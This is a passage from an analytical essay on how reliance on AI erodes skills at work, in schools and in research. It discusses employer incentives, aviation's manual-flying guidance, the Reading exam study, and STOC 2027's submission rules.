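Osmani's advice is hard to follow for someone whose employer rewards speed. Given the same list of bugs, one junior programmer might spend a day finding the cause of a single bug and learn how that part of the system works, while another has an agent fix eight. At the end of the week, their manager can see who fixed more bugs but not who would cope better if the agent made a serious mistake. The first programmer may therefore get the worse review, despite having made the better choice for the long term.

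Anthropic recognises this in its summary of the Trio experiment, saying that junior staff may rely on AI to finish quickly "given time constraints and organizational pressures", and that their skills may suffer. It advises managers to think about how they introduce AI and to consider systems that keep engineers learning as they work. But it doesn't suggest how much time to set aside for learning, or what a manager should do when this would delay a product.

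Slowing down may set teams back less than managers fear. Engineering teams that eased the pressure to produce and made room for learning ended up about 18 months ahead of others, according to the summary of ADI Pod's *The Psychology of Software Teams with Dr. Cat Hicks* (2026), a podcast episode with a psychologist who studies software developers.

If extra time for learning does put teams ahead, employers could protect skills and get more done. But the summary doesn't define "ahead" or describe how it was measured. Well-run teams may also be better able to ease the pressure, so the extra time might not be what put them ahead.

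Employers could at least check whether AI is weakening their staff's skills. *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability* (Turner, 2026) presents Vishal Kapoor's argument that organisations should measure whether their staff can still reason without AI, as well as what AI automates. The article supports this with the MIT essay study, which is weak evidence of lasting harm, but the proposal doesn't depend on that study. An accounting firm, for example, could ask its staff to look for errors in a set of accounts without AI once or twice a year, and see whether their results got worse.

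The next step is to schedule practice, and aviation offers a precedent. After finding an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines in 2013 that relying continuously on automatic flight systems does not reinforce pilots' manual flying skills. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Airlines have a strong reason to do this, because a pilot may suddenly have to take over with hundreds of people on board.

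None of the employers described here has a similar policy for AI. The Anthropic engineer who sometimes solved problems without Claude to stay sharp did so by choice. Hospitals may have the strongest reason to adopt such a policy, since a doctor may have to examine a patient when the AI system is off. Lost skill does less harm in a marketing department, where it is also easier to put off thinking about the problem.

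Individual choice therefore isn't enough where an employer measures only output. People who practise without AI work more slowly, while part of the benefit goes to an employer who may not notice it. A manager who set aside even two hours a week for work without AI, and didn't count those hours against anyone, would remove much of that disadvantage.

### Exams and rules in schools

Schools and universities have more power than most employers to require unassisted work, since they can put students in a room without a computer. They find it much harder to control what students do at home. In a study at the University of Reading in Britain, published in 2024 as *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues submitted answers written entirely by AI to unsupervised online psychology exams without telling the markers. The markers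 failed to flag 94% of the AI's answers, which on average got better grades than real students' work.

A ban on AI in homework is therefore hard to enforce if it relies on teachers recognising AI's writing, and today's models write better than the one in that study. The University of Sydney instead generally lets students use AI in unsupervised assessments, while staff decide whether to allow it in supervised ones. The university has given up on policing work done at home, but part of every degree should still reflect what students can do under controlled conditions.

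Supervised exams make grades more trustworthy, but they don't necessarily make students learn. The Turkish students knew they would be examined without laptops, but many still copied answers during practice, which also counted towards their grades. To get students to practise properly, schools may need to hold exams without AI and also stop giving marks for correct homework.

Some students work steadily only because homework counts toward their grade, and they might do less of it if it didn't. Exams also reward people who work well under time pressure, and they are a poor test of the ability to carry out a long research project. Teachers could instead ask students a few questions in person about work they have handed in. A student who used AI to improve an essay could explain its argument, while one who had AI write it might struggle. The main obstacle is teachers' time, because ten minutes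 with each of 120 students would take 20 hours.

The evidence on these measures is thin. The Reading study measured how easily AI can pass unnoticed, but didn't test whether supervised exams improve learning. The trial at 19 universities tested AI tools in redesigned courses, so it can't show what a change in exams or rules would achieve alone.

### A conference that makes authors explain their papers

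Researchers now face a version of the same problem. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) writes that it is becoming more common for AI to do almost all the work behind papers as good as those at major conferences in theoretical computer science. Conferences in the field have long treated a good paper as a sign that its authors understand the subject. That assumption fails if AI can supply the ideas, the proof and the text.

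STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded with experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors can submit at most five papers, and their submissions are public and carry their names.

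The committee lets both authors and reviewers use AI, so a mathematician can have AI find a proof and then study it until she can explain it. The rules target people who submit a proof without doing that studying, which is close to Osmani's distinction between offloading and surrender. Making submissions public also gives authors a reason to understand their papers, since a colleague could ask about any of them.

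Despite the rules, STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions by November 2026, compared with about 800 for earlier editions. The rules may still have helped, since there might have been even more submissions without the limit and the video. With this many papers, reviewers would face a lot of work if they tried to judge authors' understanding themselves.

A recorded video is also easier to fake than a conversation. An author could spend an afternoon rehearsing a clear script written by AI and then read it aloud. Unscripted questions would be a better test, but 15 minutes of questions on each of 1,665 papers would take a committee more than 400 hours.
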